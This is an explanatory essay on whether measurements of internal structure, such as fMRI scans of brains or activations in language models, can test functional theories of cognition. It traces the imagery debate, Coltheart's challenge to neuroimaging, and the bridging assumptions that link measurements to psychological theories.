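# Can measurements of a system's internal structure test theories of what it does?

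## What the question is, and what is measured in brains and networks

Cognitive psychology explains what people do by describing the mental processes that lead from perception to response. Such a description is a functional theory. It states what a system computes and by which processes, but not which physical parts carry them out. For a long time psychologists tested these theories mainly against behaviour, chiefly errors and response times. Brain scanners gave them a second source of data, and they have argued for decades over whether they can use scans to decide between two theories of the mind. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs, now face the same question. They can record every number inside a language model, and they want to know whether they can tell from those numbers which process the model uses.

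### Pictures or propositions

A dispute about mental imagery shows why researchers might want to measure a system's internal structure. People asked whether a tilted letter R is normal or mirror-reversed take longer to answer the further the letter is turned from upright. Many say they rotate an image of the letter in their mind until it is upright. Imagery theorists, including Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn, held that the mind stores visual information in a separate, picture-like spatial format. Their opponents held that the mind stores both what people see and what they read as abstract propositions, which are statement-like units that can be true or false.

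Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could never decide between the picture and propositional theories, because each can be made to mimic the other. The picture theory can be written as three functions. E encodes the stimulus, T transforms the code (here, by many small rotations) and D produces a decision from the result, so the response to a stimulus S is D(T(E(S))). If a function f translates each picture into a different set of propositions, then f has an inverse, and a propositional theory can use the encoding E* = fE, the transformation T* = fTf⁻¹ and the decision rule D* = Df⁻¹. Each f cancels with its inverse, and the response is again D(T(E(S))).

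The predicted response times are also alike. Under the propositional theory, the mind can store the letter as a set of lines with angles and change the angles a little at each step, without having to translate anything back into a picture. Anderson thought this was no more arbitrary than rotating a picture a little at each step.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support the conclusion. He questioned, among other things, the assumption that an invertible function f exists. This is a serious objection, because if pictures keep a detail that propositions leave out, no such function exists, and an experiment that depends on that detail could distinguish the theories. But propositional theorists can usually add the missing detail, and their theory can then mimic the pictorial one again.

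Anderson therefore looked for other grounds. He thought that parsimony favoured one propositional code for everything, while efficiency favoured several specialised codes. He granted that watching a brain operate on pictures or on propositions would settle the issue, but he saw no prospect of doing so, and he thought that the physiological data of the day required riskier inferences than behavioural data did. Psychologists knew, for instance, that the right hemisphere is better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones. But a propositional theorist could answer that the right hemisphere stores the propositions about visual matters, or that it holds the procedures for spatial tasks and applies them to propositions.

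Brain scanners later supplied much better data. Early visual cortex, the first cortical region to process signals from the eyes, is laid out like a map, so neighbouring points in the scene drive neighbouring neurons. In *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, Dijkstra (2024) recalls the hope that activity there during imagery would be decisive evidence that mental images are like pictures. She notes that researchers still dispute what the region does during imagery, more than three decades after the first scanning studies. One reason is that imagining something may work by suppressing irrelevant activity, so the region could take part while its overall activity stayed level or fell.

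A recent disagreement concerns people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*. UNSW's summary of the study, *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), reports that their primary visual cortex became active when they tried to form images, and concludes that any images they produce remain unconscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, accept that the scans contain something but deny that it is imagery, because the patterns do not resemble those of perception. The two sides disagree about what a pattern must look like to count as an image, which more scans of the same kind cannot settle.

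### Task, algorithm and implementation

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system, and these levels help clarify what the imagery theorists disagreed about. A cash register illustrates them (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At the level of the task, which Marr called "computational", the register adds prices. At the level of the algorithm, it represents the prices in some notation and follows a procedure for adding them. With decimal numerals, it might add the units first and carry a one whenever a column passes nine; it could also use binary or Roman numerals. At the level of implementation, it consists of toothed wheels or silicon circuits.

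A functional theory belongs to the upper two levels. Picture theorists and propositional theorists agreed that the task was to tell a letter from its mirror image, but disagreed about the algorithm. Two customers could similarly see the same correct totals on a cash register and disagree about whether it works in decimal or binary.

Opening a calculating machine can sometimes show which algorithm it uses. If each part of its register has only two stable positions, the register is unlikely to store one decimal digit per part, and a register that cannot pass anything from one column to the next cannot carry. Facts about implementation can thus rule out algorithms, but they seldom leave just one. An algorithm constrains its implementation even less, since wheels and circuits can both run the decimal procedure. Multiple realizability is the claim that many different physical structures can carry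 out one function, and some philosophers have concluded from it that psychology has little to learn from the brain.

### What a scanner records

Whether researchers can look inside a system depends on the instrument. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how neural activity changes the signal. Neurons that become more active use more oxygen, typically 10 to 15 per cent more. Blood flow to the area then rises by 30 to 50 per cent, bringing more oxygen than the tissue consumes. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen weakens the magnetic signal, so when the extra blood flushes it out, the signal rises by less than one per cent. This is the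 blood oxygenation level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

The fMRI signal is slow, peaking four to six seconds after the neural activity and taking 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline. A person judges a tilted letter in about a second, so every step of the supposed rotation is over before the signal peaks. The signal is also coarse in space. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, often two or three millimetres on a side, and returns one number for each. Even at the finest settings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* puts below one millimetre, a voxel averages over very many neurons. If half of them fire more and the other half less, the reading may hardly change. The signal also tracks the inputs that reach an area, and the processing within it, more closely than the spikes its neurons send to distant areas.

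Blood reaches the whole brain all the time, so a single reading means little, and experimenters compare two conditions instead. In a simple design, a volunteer alternates between tapping their fingers for 30 seconds and resting for 30 seconds. The analyst then fits the equation Y = Xβ + ε to each voxel separately. Y is the voxel's signal over time, X holds the time course expected if the voxel responded to each condition, and ε is noise. The fitted weights β give the strength of the response to each condition. The voxel's "activation" by the task is the weight for the task minus the weight for the control condition, and a statistical test identifies the voxels where this difference is too large to attribute to noise.

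The coloured patches on a published brain image mark voxels where the measured signal differed between the main task and a control task. Changing the control task can therefore change the map, even when the volunteers do exactly the same thing in the main task. The philosopher Adina Roskies has warned against reading these images as photographs of a brain at work, since they lack many of the features that make photographs good evidence.

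Researchers dispute how well the BOLD signal tracks neural activity. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 volunteers during mental arithmetic, a memory task, a control task and rest, measuring the BOLD signal and estimating oxygen consumption. In about 40 per cent of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. This happens because the signal depends on the balance between the oxygen that blood supplies and the oxygen that tissue uses. If oxygen use rises by 23 per cent and blood flow by only 5 per cent, a standard model predicts that the signal will fall by 1.3 per cent, even though the tissue is working harder.

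The 40 per cent figure is uncertain, because measurements in single voxels are noisy and the voxel-level estimates of oxygen use drew partly on the BOLD data themselves. Averaged over larger areas, rises in BOLD did accompany rises in oxygen use, but it was unclear what falls in BOLD meant. *Task-evoked deactivations* measured glucose use instead, and found that during a card-sorting task consumption rose in parts of the frontal and cingulate cortex where the BOLD signal stayed flat or dropped. A drop in BOLD signal is therefore weak evidence that an area did less.

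### What an activation is

In an artificial neural network, "activation" has a different and much simpler meaning. A network consists of units, each of which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight set during training, and adds up the products. The unit then applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and the result is its activation. With inputs of 4 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1, and so is the activation. The units are arranged in layers, and the list of activations from one layer is the input to the next.

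Most current language models are transformers, which apply this scheme to text. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer then revises the lists in two steps. The first step, called attention, adds to each token's list a weighted mixture of information from the lists of the tokens before it. The second step runs each list separately through a small network of ordinary units and adds the result to the list. After the last layer, the transformer converts the final token's list into a probability for every token that might come next.

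All these intermediate lists are activations. Interpretability researchers search them for features, directions or components that may represent something, such as the language of the text.

### Complete access and what it leaves out

Anyone who holds the weights of a transformer can read every activation at every layer. If the software settings are fixed, a second run on the same text gives the same numbers. Researchers can also overwrite any of these numbers during a run and see how the output changes. Companies that keep their weights private reserve most of this access for themselves and people they approve. A neuroscientist using fMRI gets a delayed, averaged signal from each voxel, from a brain that has changed since the last trial, and can rarely alter a chosen part of a healthy volunteer's brain precisely. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive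 Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that neuroscience and AI interpretability share their goals and many of their difficulties, but differ in how accessible the physical system is.

Better access removes errors that come from the instrument, but a record of what the parts did does not by itself explain what function that activity served. For example, biologists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections, but He and colleagues note that the map alone did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. The worm is an imperfect parallel, because a wiring map omits the activity that a transformer's record includes. Speech is a closer parallel. According to Vilas and colleagues, researchers had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood what each part contributed only after someone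 had proposed a sequence of computational steps to look for.

A perfect record of a machine's movements can still leave open what it computes. Suppose the cash register has two wheels, and someone has logged their positions after every sale. The wheels now show 2 and 7, or 27. When the cashier keys in 5, they move to 3 and 2, so the machine has added. Now suppose each wheel also has a second row of digits in reverse order, with 9 beside 0, 8 beside 1 and so on. In that row, the same movement changes 72 to 67, so the machine has subtracted. The log fits both readings equally well. Choosing between them requires a rule that says which position stands for which digit, and that rule has to be justified by something outside the log, such as which row the cashier reads.

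A rule like this is a bridging assumption, which links a term in a functional theory to something measurable inside the system. Without such an assumption, a theory that describes only functions makes no predictions about internal measurements.

Psychologists also call such statements linking hypotheses. Brown (2012), in *Common ground for behavioural and neuroimaging research*, points out that purely behavioural work depends on them too, for example when a psychologist treats a digit-span score as a measure of working memory. In the imagery debate, the bridging assumption was that activity in early visual cortex indicates a picture-like format, and the argument over aphantasia is about whether to accept it. Brain maps, activity patterns, readings from a network and experiments that alter its parts each rest on their own assumptions, and how much each can show about function depends on what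 those assumptions are and whether anyone can check them.

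## Why measurements need assumptions that link them to functions

In 2006 the psychologist Max Coltheart claimed that no brain-imaging study had yet produced data that could distinguish between competing psychological theories, and he invited neuroimagers to prove him wrong. He would accept data that only made one theory more likely than its rival. But he required two theories worded purely in psychological terms, a pattern of imaging data that one theory predicted and the other ruled out, and a study showing whether that pattern occurred.

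Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, showed that nobody could meet these conditions as Coltheart had stated them. A theory worded purely in psychological terms can describe only inputs (such as a letter on a screen), outputs (such as a key press) and functions (such as rotating an image). Its testable predictions must therefore also be about inputs, outputs and functions. X is about which parts of the brain were active, so neither X nor its absence follows from the theory. The same holds for the rival theory, so the two theories cannot make different predictions about X.

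One argument is that measurements of a system's structure cannot by themselves test theories of its function, because the two are described in different terms. The argument doesn't depend on facts about brains or scanners, so it applies equally to artificial networks. For example, according to one theory, a language model might answer 36 + 59 by recalling a stored total. According to another, it might add the units, carry the one and add the tens. Neither theory includes claims about layers or activations, so even a complete record of the activations contradicts neither.

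*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that psychologists face this problem when they study large AI models as stand-ins for people. A model may match people on a task while using different representations or a different algorithm. To find out whether it does, researchers have to propose which activations correspond to which part of the psychological theory. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compared interpretability with neuroscience and found that both fields repeatedly have trouble inferring mechanisms from what they observe.

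### Adding the missing premise

Roskies doubted that Coltheart meant to set an impossible task. If he had, he could have given the argument above instead of rebutting his challengers' studies one by one. She therefore amended the challenge to allow bridging assumptions. Suppose theory A holds that a task requires function F, and theory B holds that it does not. Neither theory alone predicts anything about a scan. But if we assume that region R is active when, and only when, the brain performs F, theory A predicts activity in R during the task and theory B predicts none. This assumption is part of neither theory, and both sides have to accept it before the scan can count for or against either theory.

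Roskies also proposed a general bridging assumption that isn't tied to a particular region: activity in the same structures is evidence for the same functions, and activity in different structures is evidence for different functions. With this assumption, a scan showing that two tasks engage separate networks supports the theory that they require separate processes, even if nobody knows what either network does. Coltheart could hardly dismiss this assumption, since he had said he accepted some systematic mapping from psychological function to brain structure. Yet he had rejected several of the studies offered to him, saying that they tested theories about the brain and not about cognition.

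Coltheart later described the situation much as Roskies did. In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, Coltheart (2013) wrote that a cognitive theory makes no predictions about scans until someone adds explicit proposals about how cognition relates to the brain. Whether scans can inform the theory then depends on how plausible those proposals are. So the argument from the missing vocabulary shows that researchers need bridging assumptions, but not that they cannot have any. The dispute is then about which assumptions deserve belief.

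### Bridge laws that state identities

Ernest Nagel discussed such assumptions in *The Structure of Science* (1961), where he asked what it would take to reduce one science to another, that is, to derive its laws from those of a more basic science. The two sciences usually have different vocabularies, so the derivation needs extra statements, which philosophers call bridge laws, to connect their terms. *reductive explanation between psychology and neuroscience* (2020) gives the two conditions that Nagel's model imposes. Connectability requires bridge laws to link the terms of the two theories, and derivability requires the higher-level laws to follow logically from the lower-level laws together with the bridge laws.

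Nathan and Del Pinal, in *Mapping the Mind*, set out the logic in symbols. Suppose psychologists propose the law P₁ → P₂, meaning that anything in mental state P₁ goes on to mental state P₂. Suppose neuroscientists have found the law N₁ → N₂ for two neural states. The psychological law follows if there are two bridge laws:

P₁ ↔ N₁

P₂ ↔ N₂

Anything in state P₁ is in N₁, anything in N₁ goes on to N₂, and anything in N₂ is in P₂. The double arrow expresses an identity, as when chemists say that water is H₂O and table salt is NaCl. A chemist who explains why NaCl dissolves in H₂O has also explained why salt dissolves in water. With bridge laws this strong, neuroscientists could confirm or refute a psychological law just by studying neurons.

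The trouble is that such identities are rare. Hilary Putnam (1967) and Jerry Fodor (1974) used multiple realizability to argue against them. If a state such as pain can occur in creatures with very different bodies, the bridge law changes its form. In place of P₁ ↔ N₁ there is a list:

P₁ ↔ N₁ or N₂ or … or Nₙ

Many philosophers therefore regarded psychology as autonomous from neuroscience.

Coltheart drew on the same idea in 2004 when he described a position he called "ultra-cognitive-neuropsychological". On this view, facts about the brain place no limits on how the mind might process information, just as knowing everything about a computer's hardware reveals nothing important about its software. Roskies thought this was wrong about both brains and computers.

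The analogy is persuasive if "hardware" means the circuit diagram. A laptop can run almost any program, so its wiring gives little hint of which one is running. A record of what its memory held at each moment is more informative, because a program that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items produces different memory states from one that repeatedly picks out the smallest item. The record can rule out one of these programs if an engineer knows which memory cells hold the list, which is a bridging assumption. Scans and activations resemble the memory record more than the circuit diagram. Brains also differ from laptops in having specialised parts. As Roskies points out, damage to a small area can disrupt one ability and leave others intact, which would be surprising if any part could do any job.

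Multiple realizability is also less of an obstacle to experiments than it is to Nagel's programme. David Lewis (1969) replied that bridge laws can be restricted to a domain, with one law for pain in humans and another for pain in octopuses. A psychologist choosing between two theories of human memory does not need a law that covers octopuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argued that multiple realization is less likely than philosophers had supposed, because neuroscientists use psychological criteria when they map the brain.

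Even if a bridge law is restricted to humans, researchers can't use it without knowing which neural state it identifies with a function. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how the brain carries out early vision and other basic sensory functions. They have no comparable account of language or decision-making, and many of the disputes psychologists want to settle with scans are about functions like these.

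### Linking propositions in the study of vision

In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley proposed what he called a linking hypothesis: if two stimuli send physically indistinguishable signals from the sense organs to the brain, the person's reports of the resulting sensations must be indistinguishable too. Colour vision, for example, relies on three classes of cone, which are light-sensitive cells in the eye. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can have exactly the same effect on all three classes. Brindley's hypothesis implies that those two lights must look the same.

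Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013) explain in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* that if a person can tell two stimuli apart, the stimuli must affect the brain differently. At least one neuron must therefore respond differently to them, and neuroscientists can look for it. But if two stimuli seem the same, nothing follows directly about brain states. For example, a person who has lost colour vision through damage to the cortex may see two lights as the same even though the cones respond to them differently.

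Nearly all neuroscientists accept the underlying idea that a difference in perception requires a difference in the brain. But an assumption this safe seldom helps anyone choose between theories. For example, picture theorists and propositional theorists can both accept that two different mental images go with two different brain states. Morgan and colleagues add that the hypothesis covers only what people can discriminate, not how things appear to them, so it leaves out illusions. They find no clear linking hypothesis for illusions.

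The vision scientist Davida Teller wanted bolder statements, and in 1984 she described a family of linking propositions. The most testable have the form "people perceive X whenever neurons Y are in one of the states Z". Such a statement names particular neurons and states, so an experiment can contradict it. For example, area MT, a part of the visual cortex, is a strong candidate for the neural basis of seeing motion. *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"* (Movshon, 2013) cites evidence that the experience of motion can run directly counter to what activity in MT would predict. So MT cannot be the only place where activity determines what motion a person sees.

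Movshon doubts that any compact group of neurons plays such a role. Anatomists have found at least two thirds of the possible connections between visual areas, so signals can take many routes, and the neurons Y may be scattered across much of the brain. He also thinks some of Teller's other propositions are too broad to test. A bridging assumption therefore has to be specific enough to help choose between theories, though being more specific also makes it more likely to be false.

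### Laws that only associate

An experimenter can treat a structural measurement as evidence of a function without assuming that the structure and the function are identical. Similarly, a lit window is a fairly good sign that someone is at home, even though some people sit in the dark. But the sign is worthless on a street where the lamps run on timers.

Nathan and Del Pinal argue that most of the bridge laws now used in cognitive neuroscience are associative, meaning that they only let a researcher reliably infer a mental state from a neural state, or the reverse. A reductive law would identify the two states, so that each occurs if and only if the other does. Amygdala activity, for example, is associated with fear, but it also accompanies the perception of smells and of unfamiliar things, and some episodes of fear may occur without it. Fear and amygdala activity are therefore not the same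 event. Even so, if an experiment involves no smells and nothing unfamiliar, greater amygdala activity in one condition raises the probability that this condition frightened people more.

Unlike reductive laws, associative laws hold only with some probability, which depends on the task, but they are compatible with multiple realizability. If recollecting a word produces different patterns of activity in two people, a researcher can establish a separate associative law for each of them without knowing how their neurons carry out the recollection. Nathan and Del Pinal think critics have overlooked this possibility because both supporters and opponents of reduction assumed that neuroscience could help psychology only by finding the mechanisms behind mental functions.

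The price is that associative laws give only uncertain support. The evidence from a scan can be no stronger than the law behind it.

### How much a doubtful assumption is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how doubt about the bridging assumption weakens a test between two theories. Let r be the probability that the assumption holds. If it holds, theory A predicts result X and theory B predicts not-X. If it fails, neither theory bears on X, and X has probability one half under both.

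If A is true, X is certain when the assumption holds and has an even chance when it fails, so its probability is r + (1 − r)/2, which equals (1 + r)/2. If B is true, X can occur only when the assumption fails, so its probability is (1 − r)/2. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more probable X is under A than under B:

P(X | A) / P(X | B) = (1 + r) / (1 − r)

The last column below gives the confidence in A that a person who began undecided should have after seeing X.

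| Probability that the assumption holds (r) | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in A after X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 95% |

The scan provides no evidence at r = 0, which is the situation Coltheart's original conditions create, but strong evidence at r = 0.9.

Roskies considered several reasons to doubt her general assumption, and each is a reason to set r low. One cubic millimetre of brain tissue contains about 100,000 neurons, so a single voxel may include several networks with different functions. Larger regions also serve more than one function, so we can't tell from activity in a region which function it is performing. The brain also contains duplicates, such as patches of primary visual cortex that seem to process different parts of the visual field in the same way, so activity in two places need not mean two functions.

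She replied that all of this is a matter of degree. Two active regions might be doing the same thing, but because the brain is so specialised, they are usually more likely to be doing different things. To establish that scans are irrelevant, a sceptic would have to show that functions overlap or repeat so thoroughly that no experiment favours either theory.

This reply keeps r above zero, but an r of 0.1 would raise an undecided person's confidence only from 50 to 55 per cent. Roskies concluded that imaging studies had already met the amended challenge. She may be right on a strict reading of "evidence in favour". But Coltheart had asked for good reason to favour one theory, and a general belief that structure and function are related may not provide one. Researchers need evidence about the particular regions and functions in their experiment.

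Scanning more volunteers in the same experiment does not make a doubtful bridging assumption any more likely to be true. If the region does not do what the researchers think it does, it will not do so in the additional volunteers either, so the ratio stays at 4 when r is 0.6. If a second experiment relied on an unrelated assumption with the same r and also favoured A, the ratio would rise to 16.

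The ratio also depends on the choice of one half as the probability of X when the assumption fails. Some regions respond to almost any demanding task, so this probability could be higher. If it were 0.9, then at r = 0.6 the ratio would drop from 4 to about 2.7.

People who are already confident in a theory can reasonably respond to a scan that counts against it by mostly blaming the bridging assumption. If someone is 90 per cent sure of A and 60 per cent sure of the assumption, a scan showing not-X should lower their confidence in A to 69 per cent and in the assumption to 23 per cent. A scan can therefore settle an argument between committed opponents only if they both trusted the assumption beforehand.

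Most experiments need more than one assumption. In 2008, Birte Forstmann and colleagues published a study of how people trade accuracy for speed. According to the psychological theory, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold and then respond, and they lower the threshold when they are in a hurry. A theory of the brain holds that the striatum, a structure below the cortex, and areas connected with it adjust this threshold. The researchers told volunteers in a scanner to be fast on some trials and careful on others. In *Common ground for behavioural and neuroimaging research*, Brown, one of the researchers, lists what they had to assume: that the instruction changes the threshold, that a change in the threshold comes with a change in activity in the relevant structures, and that the BOLD signal rises with activity in the striatum. If three such assumptions were independent and each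 had a probability of 0.9, all of them would hold with a probability of 0.73, and the likelihood ratio would be about 6 instead of 19.

### Behaviour needs bridges too

Response times need bridging assumptions, just as digit-span scores do. To predict from a theory of mental rotation that people take longer to respond when a letter is turned further, a psychologist must assume that each small rotation takes time and that the mind performs the rotations one after another.

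Brown uses this point to argue that critics should not single out neuroimaging. He cites a 1988 review in which John Dunn and Kim Kirsner documented many behavioural studies that had reached unsupported conclusions because they relied on untested links. He thinks memory research still relies on such links. For example, psychologists have used people's confidence that they saw a word before to judge whether they recollected it or merely found it familiar, and he says nobody has carefully tested that link.

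Behavioural data still test functional theories more directly than brain data do. Functional theories already have terms for outputs, so predicting the wrong key press counts against a theory without any further claim about what happens inside the system. They have no such terms for brain regions. A defender of behavioural methods can add that some of the links between behaviour and function are also better tested. Brown himself describes the link between complex digit-span scores and working memory as well understood and carefully tested, and few claims about what a brain region does are as well established.

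Researchers have extensively tested one assumption used to infer function from brain scans, that the BOLD signal rises with the firing of nearby neurons. In 2000, Geraint Rees and colleagues compared fMRI signals with recordings from neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, and found that a 1 per cent change in BOLD corresponded to about nine spikes per second. But in 2009, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Aniruddha Das reported that when a stimulus came at regular intervals, the BOLD signal changed before it without a matching change in firing. Brown judged that the balance of evidence supported the link, at least in well-defined structures whose neurons are mostly alike. The more recent finding that BOLD and oxygen use often move in opposite directions gives some reason for more caution. Even if the link holds, a researcher testing a functional theory still has to connect neurons to functions, which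 is usually the weaker step.

### Fixing the bridge before the experiment

A bridging assumption can be tested only if researchers commit to it before they see the result. For example, ACT-R, which explains thinking in terms of components such as memory retrieval, began as a purely psychological theory. In 2003 Yulin Qin and colleagues scanned people while they manipulated symbols, and found that the theory's memory-retrieval component could predict how the BOLD signal in the left prefrontal cortex rose and fell. This finding did not test ACT-R, because if some other region had shown the right time course, the researchers would presumably have linked retrieval to that region instead.

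As Brown points out, the criticism applies only to the first study. Once the researchers had tied retrieval to the left prefrontal cortex, later experiments could contradict them. If a task demanded a lot of retrieval and the region did not respond as predicted, either the link or the theory would be wrong. Two later studies, in 2003 and 2008, supported the link. But a researcher who moved retrieval to a new region after every failed prediction would face the same criticism as Qin and colleagues' first study.

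An assumption also needs support from data other than the result it helps to interpret. In the calculation above, a person who considers A and B equally likely learns nothing about the bridging assumption from X, because X has a probability of one half whether or not the assumption holds.

It can come from an earlier stage of the same experiment. Nathan and Del Pinal describe a study of how people recognise words they have seen before. Psychologists agreed that people can either recollect specific details or rely on a vague sense of familiarity. According to one theory, people use recollection whenever they can and use familiarity only when recollection fails. According to the other, neither is the default, and cues in the situation determine which one people use.

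The volunteers first studied words in the singular or plural, such as "shoe" or "shoes". In some scanning blocks, the researchers told them to recall details of the image they had formed while studying, and to say yes only if they succeeded. In other blocks, they told them to answer by familiarity and ignore any details. A computer program called a classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of block from patterns of activity across many voxels. The researchers tested its accuracy on blocks they had held back, then applied it to trials on which the volunteers could decide as they liked. On trials where both sorts of information were available, the default theory predicted patterns of recollection throughout. The classifier instead detected a mixture of recollection and familiarity patterns, which favoured the other theory.

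Here the researchers fixed the bridging assumption in advance and measured its reliability on data not used in the final comparison. But the procedure assumes that people told to ignore details and go by familiarity actually do so, and that a pattern found under instructions reflects the same process when people choose for themselves. The researchers could check the classifier's accuracy only where they already knew, or thought they knew, which process people were using.

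That requirement limits which theories scans can test. When English speakers say "it is raining", they usually mean that it is raining where they are. Some linguists hold that the sentence's grammar contains a hidden place for the location, while others hold that the listener adds it when working out the meaning. Both theories are precise, and a scan could help researchers choose between them if they knew which activity went with grammar and which with meaning. To find that out, they would need tasks that engage one without the other, but in ordinary language the two almost always work together. Nathan and Del Pinal observe that scans have been more useful for cruder questions, such as whether a decision involved emotion or following a rule, because researchers can more easily produce each of those separately.

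## Evidence from which brain regions are active

In *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, Coltheart (2006) challenged researchers to find a study in which one theory predicts a particular imaging pattern, another predicts that it won't occur, and the results show whether it does. The journal *Cortex* published a number of attempts to meet this challenge and Coltheart's replies. Several attempts depended on whether two tasks or two kinds of response activate the same brain regions or different ones.

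Coltheart also gave examples of behavioural data that he thought did decide between theories, including one about reading aloud. English speakers cannot work out how to pronounce an irregular word such as "yacht" from its spelling. According to one theory, they need the word's meaning to pronounce it, and according to another they don't. Roe (2008) explains in *What can neuroimaging tell us about the mind?* that if meaning is necessary, every patient with damaged knowledge of meanings should misread irregular words, so a single patient who reads them normally counts against the theory. Neuropsychologists have described such patients.

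Henson (2006), replying in *Cortex*, did not accept that this settled the matter. Coltheart had cited four single cases, but Henson cited 48 patients with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of meanings. Patients who had lost more of this knowledge read irregular words less accurately. Three of them read such words normally at first but began to misread them as the disease advanced, so Coltheart's four patients may have been at an early stage. Henson concluded that one set of data rarely refutes a theory and that theories are judged by the support they accumulate, and he saw no reason to exclude scans from that support. This was close to Coltheart's standard, since he had asked only for data that made one theory more likely than another.

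### Forward inference

Forward inference uses a difference in brain activity between two conditions to infer that they engage different processes. *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) recommended it for disputes over whether two conditions differ in some process. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity over the brain, they differ in at least one function, which supports the theory that predicted a difference. As with Roskies's general assumption, this doesn't require knowing what any of the regions does. The bridging assumption is only that, within one experiment, the brain does not carry out the same process in different regions in the two conditions.

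A map with a coloured patch in one place for condition 1 and in another place for condition 2 does not establish a qualitative difference. A region without colour may also have responded, but too weakly or too noisily to pass the statistical threshold. Henson therefore asked for a direct test of whether the difference between the conditions varies from region to region, which statisticians call an interaction. Some invented readings show how it works:

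| | Baseline | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Region 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Going from condition 2 to condition 1 raises the signal by 2 in region 1 and lowers it by 2 in region 2, so the interaction is 2 − (−2) = 4. If condition 1 had raised both signals by the same amount, the interaction would have been zero.

An interaction can still come from one process. If the readings in region 2 were 0, −3 and −1, the interaction would again be 4. A single process could produce it by exciting region 1 and inhibiting region 2, with both effects stronger in condition 1.

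If one process drove both regions, and each region's signal either only rose or only fell as that process became more active, the baseline and the two conditions could be ranked by how active the process was, and the same one would have the middle reading in both regions. But in the table, condition 2 has the middle reading in region 1, and condition 1 has it in region 2. So at least two processes must be at work, even if blood flow is more sensitive to neural activity in one region than in the other. Henson acknowledged that few imaging studies had reported tests strict enough to meet his criteria.

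### Remembering and knowing

Henson's main example came from recognition memory, in which people study a list of words and later pick them out from a mix of old and new words. According to one-process theories, every word has some memory strength, studied words tend to have more of it, and people call a word old when its strength passes a threshold. Two-process theories instead distinguish recollection from familiarity.

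Psychologists tried to separate recollection from familiarity by asking people who recognized a word to answer "remember" if they recalled a detail of studying it and "know" if it merely seemed familiar. Several experimental changes affected the two answers differently, which looked like evidence for two processes. But one-process theorists could explain these results with two criteria on a single scale of memory strength, a high one for "remember" and a lower one for "know".

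In 1999 Henson and colleagues used fMRI to compare the two answers. *interpretazione dati fMRI*, a set of Italian lecture slides on the debate, describes the design. Volunteers first saw 60 words and 30 non-words and judged whether each was a word. In the scanner they then saw the 60 words again, along with 30 new ones, and answered "remember", "know" or "new".

A region in the right lateral frontal cortex was more active for "know" judgments than for "remember" judgments. Regions further back, including the posterior cingulate and left parietal cortex, were more active for "remember" judgments. Henson later noted that this interaction between region and judgment was significant, which the original paper had not reported. If a region tracks memory strength, its response to known words should lie between its responses to new and remembered ones. The frontal region responded most to known words,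 so Henson argued that the data were easier to explain with two processes than with one.

In *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, Page found it odd that the frontal region Henson had connected with familiarity was less active for remembered words than for new ones, which are not familiar. Page thought the activity might have more to do with the responses, since saying "remember" and saying "know" are different acts.

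The order of the readings also weakens the inference, because a single quantity could drive both regions. From "know" to "new" to "remember", frontal activity falls, while parietal activity stays low and then rises. That quantity cannot be memory strength, which is lowest for new words, but it could be something like certainty.

In a second study, published in 2000, Henson and colleagues asked volunteers whether each word was old or new and whether they were confident. If frontal activity reflected memory strength, it should have changed steadily from confident "new" answers, through the two kinds of unsure answer, to confident "old" ones. But it was highest for both kinds of unsure answer. The posterior cingulate still responded most to confident "old" answers. The researchers suggested a new model in which memory has a single scale of strength, but people do extra checking, or monitoring,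 when a word's strength is close to the criterion. "Know" answers would need this checking more often than "remember" answers.

Coltheart cited this revision in arguing that the 1999 scans had not distinguished the theories. Henson replied that the revised account was a new theory. It still had two processes, but only one was specific to memory.

Henson was right about this, but it did little to help his argument. The scans counted against the idea that "remember" and "know" answers differ only in memory strength, but one-process theorists did not need that idea. Page quotes one of them, Donaldson, who thought it would be silly to deny that people sometimes recollect details. He claimed that the remember/know procedure fails to identify when they do. A theorist with this view can accept a monitoring process, or even a recollection process that shows up in scans, and still keep the same account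 of how people choose their answers.

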